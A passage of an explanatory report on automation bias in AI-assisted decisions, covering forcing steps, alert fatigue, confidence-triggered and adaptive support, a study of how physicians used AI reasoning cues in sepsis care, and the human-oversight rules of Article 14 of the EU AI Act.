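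The table probably understates the difficulty, because operators are unlikely to stay as alert when errors become rarer. A physician who gets 40 pieces of AI advice a shift will see an average of two wrong ones per shift if the AI is wrong 5% of the time. If it is wrong 0.5% of the time, the average falls to one every five shifts, and there is a 37% chance of seeing no errors in any five shifts. People learn to recognise errors from examples and feedback, so a more accurate AI gives them fewer chances to learn.

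Direct evidence that professionals lose this skill is hard to find, but some results suggest they might. In experiments where members of the public did simple tasks, Zhang found that overreliance grew with repeated use of the AI. According to earlier research reviewed in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, recommendations with explanations don't seem to teach people much about the task, and outside help can leave them overconfident about doing similar tasks alone.

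Following a very reliable AI is arguably the right policy, even if it occasionally fails. Zhang credits Fok and Weld with a version of this argument, that reliance should count as appropriate if the AI was expected to do better than the person on that decision. This standard is fair to the operator, but it implies that the operator is no longer much of a safeguard. A hospital that wants physicians to catch the AI's errors could keep them in practice with old cases. These should include plenty of correct advice as well as errors, or physicians may learn to distrust all of the AI's advice.

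Forcing steps can also become less effective with repetition. Through habituation, people respond less to something that keeps recurring, such as the same question before every order. In alert fatigue, people see so many irrelevant warnings that they start dismissing the important ones too. Using a forcing step on every case risks both. If 5% of advice is wrong, 19 of every 20 interruptions concern correct advice.

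Long field studies of forcing steps for AI advice are scarce, so the most useful numbers come from older hospital software. In the *Cranky comments* study, 63% of the alert rules with at least ten comments were broken or had room for improvement. In the study of drug-interaction warnings, clinicians kept their promises to monitor patients 36% of the time. This suggests that when a forcing step has lost its effect, a hospital's records could show every field complete even though clinicians often didn't do what they promised.

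The antibiotic prompt is an encouraging exception. It reduced prescribing by about 7 percentage points in an 18-month trial. It interrupted clinicians only when they ordered a drug that was usually unnecessary, so most interruptions were justified. This suggests that repetition does less harm when the step is usually justified, although the prompt and the drug warnings differed in many other ways.

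### Using the steps selectively

An interface can interrupt operators only when a mistake could cause serious harm or the right answer is in doubt. The potential for harm is easier to identify than doubt, because it often depends on the action. A hospital could require the full sequence for every blood thinner ordered for chest pain, regardless of the AI's confidence score, and show advice without the sequence for a sprained ankle.

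Picking out doubtful cases requires an estimate of the AI's confidence. Suppose the estimate flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and the 30-second wait applies only to flagged cases. In the same 1,000 cases with 50 errors, it flags 35 wrong answers and 190 right ones. The wait now takes less than two hours instead of more than eight. It averts 5.6 errors instead of 8, and the break-even point rises from 0.84 to 2.9 points. In general,

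break-even fall = w × (wrong answers flagged / right answers flagged)

where w is the fall in acceptance of wrong advice, here 16 points.

The estimate therefore has to separate wrong answers from right ones, and good calibration on average isn't enough. Flagging cases at random would leave the break-even point at 0.84. The example assumes that the signal flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which is near the better end of what published confidence signals achieve on realistic factual questions. A signal at the weaker end would catch fewer than half of the wrong answers while flagging the same 20% of right ones.

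Even a good signal leaves some wrong answers unflagged, 15 in this example. If operators took the absence of a wait to mean that an answer was safe, and accepted all 15 instead of 64% of them, they would make 5.4 more errors, which would cancel nearly the whole gain.

The errors most likely to go undetected are the ones the AI makes with high confidence. Nguyen and colleagues propose requiring operators to match the AI's claim to a specific trend in the charts before they act, for instance when the model's confidence is low. They didn't test this, and a low-confidence trigger would have been poorly targeted in their own experiment, because they deliberately included high-confidence errors and correct answers with low confidence.

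A partial remedy is to apply the steps to a random sample of unflagged cases as well. This would show how many errors the signal misses and remind operators that an unflagged answer can be wrong. It would work slowly, because a sample of one in 20 would include, on average, fewer than one of the 15 missed errors in every 1,000 cases. The hospital would also have to repeat the check whenever the vendor changed the model.

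### Support that adapts to the person

Selective support can also vary with the person deciding. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. Participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, given details such as that person's health and goals.

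The researchers first gave 142 people different kinds of support, largely at random:

- no AI;
- an explanation without a recommendation;
- a recommendation with an explanation;
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation.

The program used these results to estimate which kind of support led to the most correct answers in each of 64 situations. Each situation combined the person's need for cognition, their earlier performance, the kind of question, and whether the AI was right.

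In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the adaptive support produced more accurate decisions than always showing a recommendation with an explanation. Some groups also outperformed the AI. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition got 75% right, compared with 71% for the AI. In the second, people with a low need for cognition got 77% right, compared with 73% for the AI.

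The gain came mainly from withholding help when the AI was wrong. The program could do this because the researchers had given it a record of which AI answers were wrong. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. With only two options, a system that could detect its own wrong answers could recommend the other option and always be right. The experiments therefore show that hiding bad advice helps people, but not that a real system could identify which advice to hide. With a real confidence estimate, the program would sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice, and the advantage might disappear.

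The findings about people may be more useful. When the advice was behind a button, people with a high need for cognition pressed it 52% of the time, compared with 21% for people with a low need, so the button came close to withholding the advice from the second group. Helping people learn also did not always protect them from errors. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more from explanations without recommendations, but they also relied more on the AI when it was wrong.

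To adapt support in this way, a workplace would have to keep data on how much each employee likes to think. The researchers warn that employers could use this data to discriminate, and argue that only the person using the system should decide what it tracks.

### What physicians did with AI cues

Intensive care physicians seem to want selective support too, though they would choose the cases differently. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied the treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They observed six care teams on rounds, then had 25 physicians in specialist training think aloud about four difficult cases from real records.

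Each physician had AI information for three of the four cases. A screen might show the patient's unusual features, an estimated risk of death, what other clinicians had done in similar cases, or a recommended treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues call these reasoning cues because each can affect the physician's thinking without being an answer to accept or reject.

Mentioning an option may be enough to make physicians consider it. One patient had too much fluid in the body, and every AI screen for that case referred in some way to diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these screens, 12 considered starting diuretics, and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered diuretics. A cue like this could remind a physician to consider an aortic tear, but it could equally draw attention to a bad option.

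Cues didn't always push physicians in the expected direction. For another patient, the AI flagged a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluids. The flag led four of the five physicians who saw it to look for more evidence, as a forcing step is supposed to, but they concluded that the problem had resolved and that the patient could tolerate more fluid. Physicians without AI were more cautious, and none gave more than a litre.

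Physicians seldom adopted advice that contradicted their first assessment. More often, the AI's advice confirmed what they already thought, or they rejected the advice and explained why. They seemed to accept advice less readily than participants in many online experiments, but this doesn't show that they relied on the AI well. The cases had no agreed right answer, so the researchers couldn't count how often physicians wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected advice. Thinking aloud to a researcher may also have made the physicians more careful.

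The physicians' comments on timing fit the order in the chest-pain example. One wanted to see the AI's list of unusual features only after forming an impression, saying "I still want to look through first myself". Physicians also saw little use for new information when a guideline already settled the decision, such as whether to start antibiotics early, but were more interested in help with decisions on which colleagues differ, such as how much fluid to give a complicated patient.

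That suggests another trigger for selective use, the amount of disagreement among experts. An advantage is that it doesn't depend on the AI's confidence in itself. But it would miss routine cases in which every physician would make the same mistake, and the case of the man with chest pain could easily look like one of those.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias. *Article 14*, a European Commission page with the text as amended in July 2026, sets out the Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. In proportion to the risk, they must build in oversight measures, specify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out, or do both.

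The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. The article doesn't require evidence that they rely on it less.

Article 14 doesn't require any of the four designs. An uncertainty display could help people interpret the output, and an evidence link could help them decide when to override it, but a provider could use other means. Unlike the FDA's test, the article doesn't include a specific criterion about whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. Requiring operators to justify only their overrides would fit the article poorly because it would discourage overrides, which the article is meant to make possible.

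The article's rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is the closest it comes to a forcing function. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is an interlock, but the article doesn't require either person to examine the images before seeing the AI's match. The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if national or EU law considers it disproportionate.

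Warning people that an AI can make errors may not achieve much on its own. In the hiring experiment described earlier, people checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly after reading such a warning, but the effect could fade over time, as with any other notice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A vendor can supply a clear evidence panel, for example, but the hospital decides whether physicians have time to read it.

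None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the burden on companies partly to late technical standards and to delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates depend on the type of system, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as including employment, migration and access to essential services;
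- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

The amendments also softened a separate duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff know enough about it.

The technical standards may matter more to designers than the article itself, because a system that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A standard on human oversight could still recommend evidence links or a commit-first step, or leave the choice to each provider.
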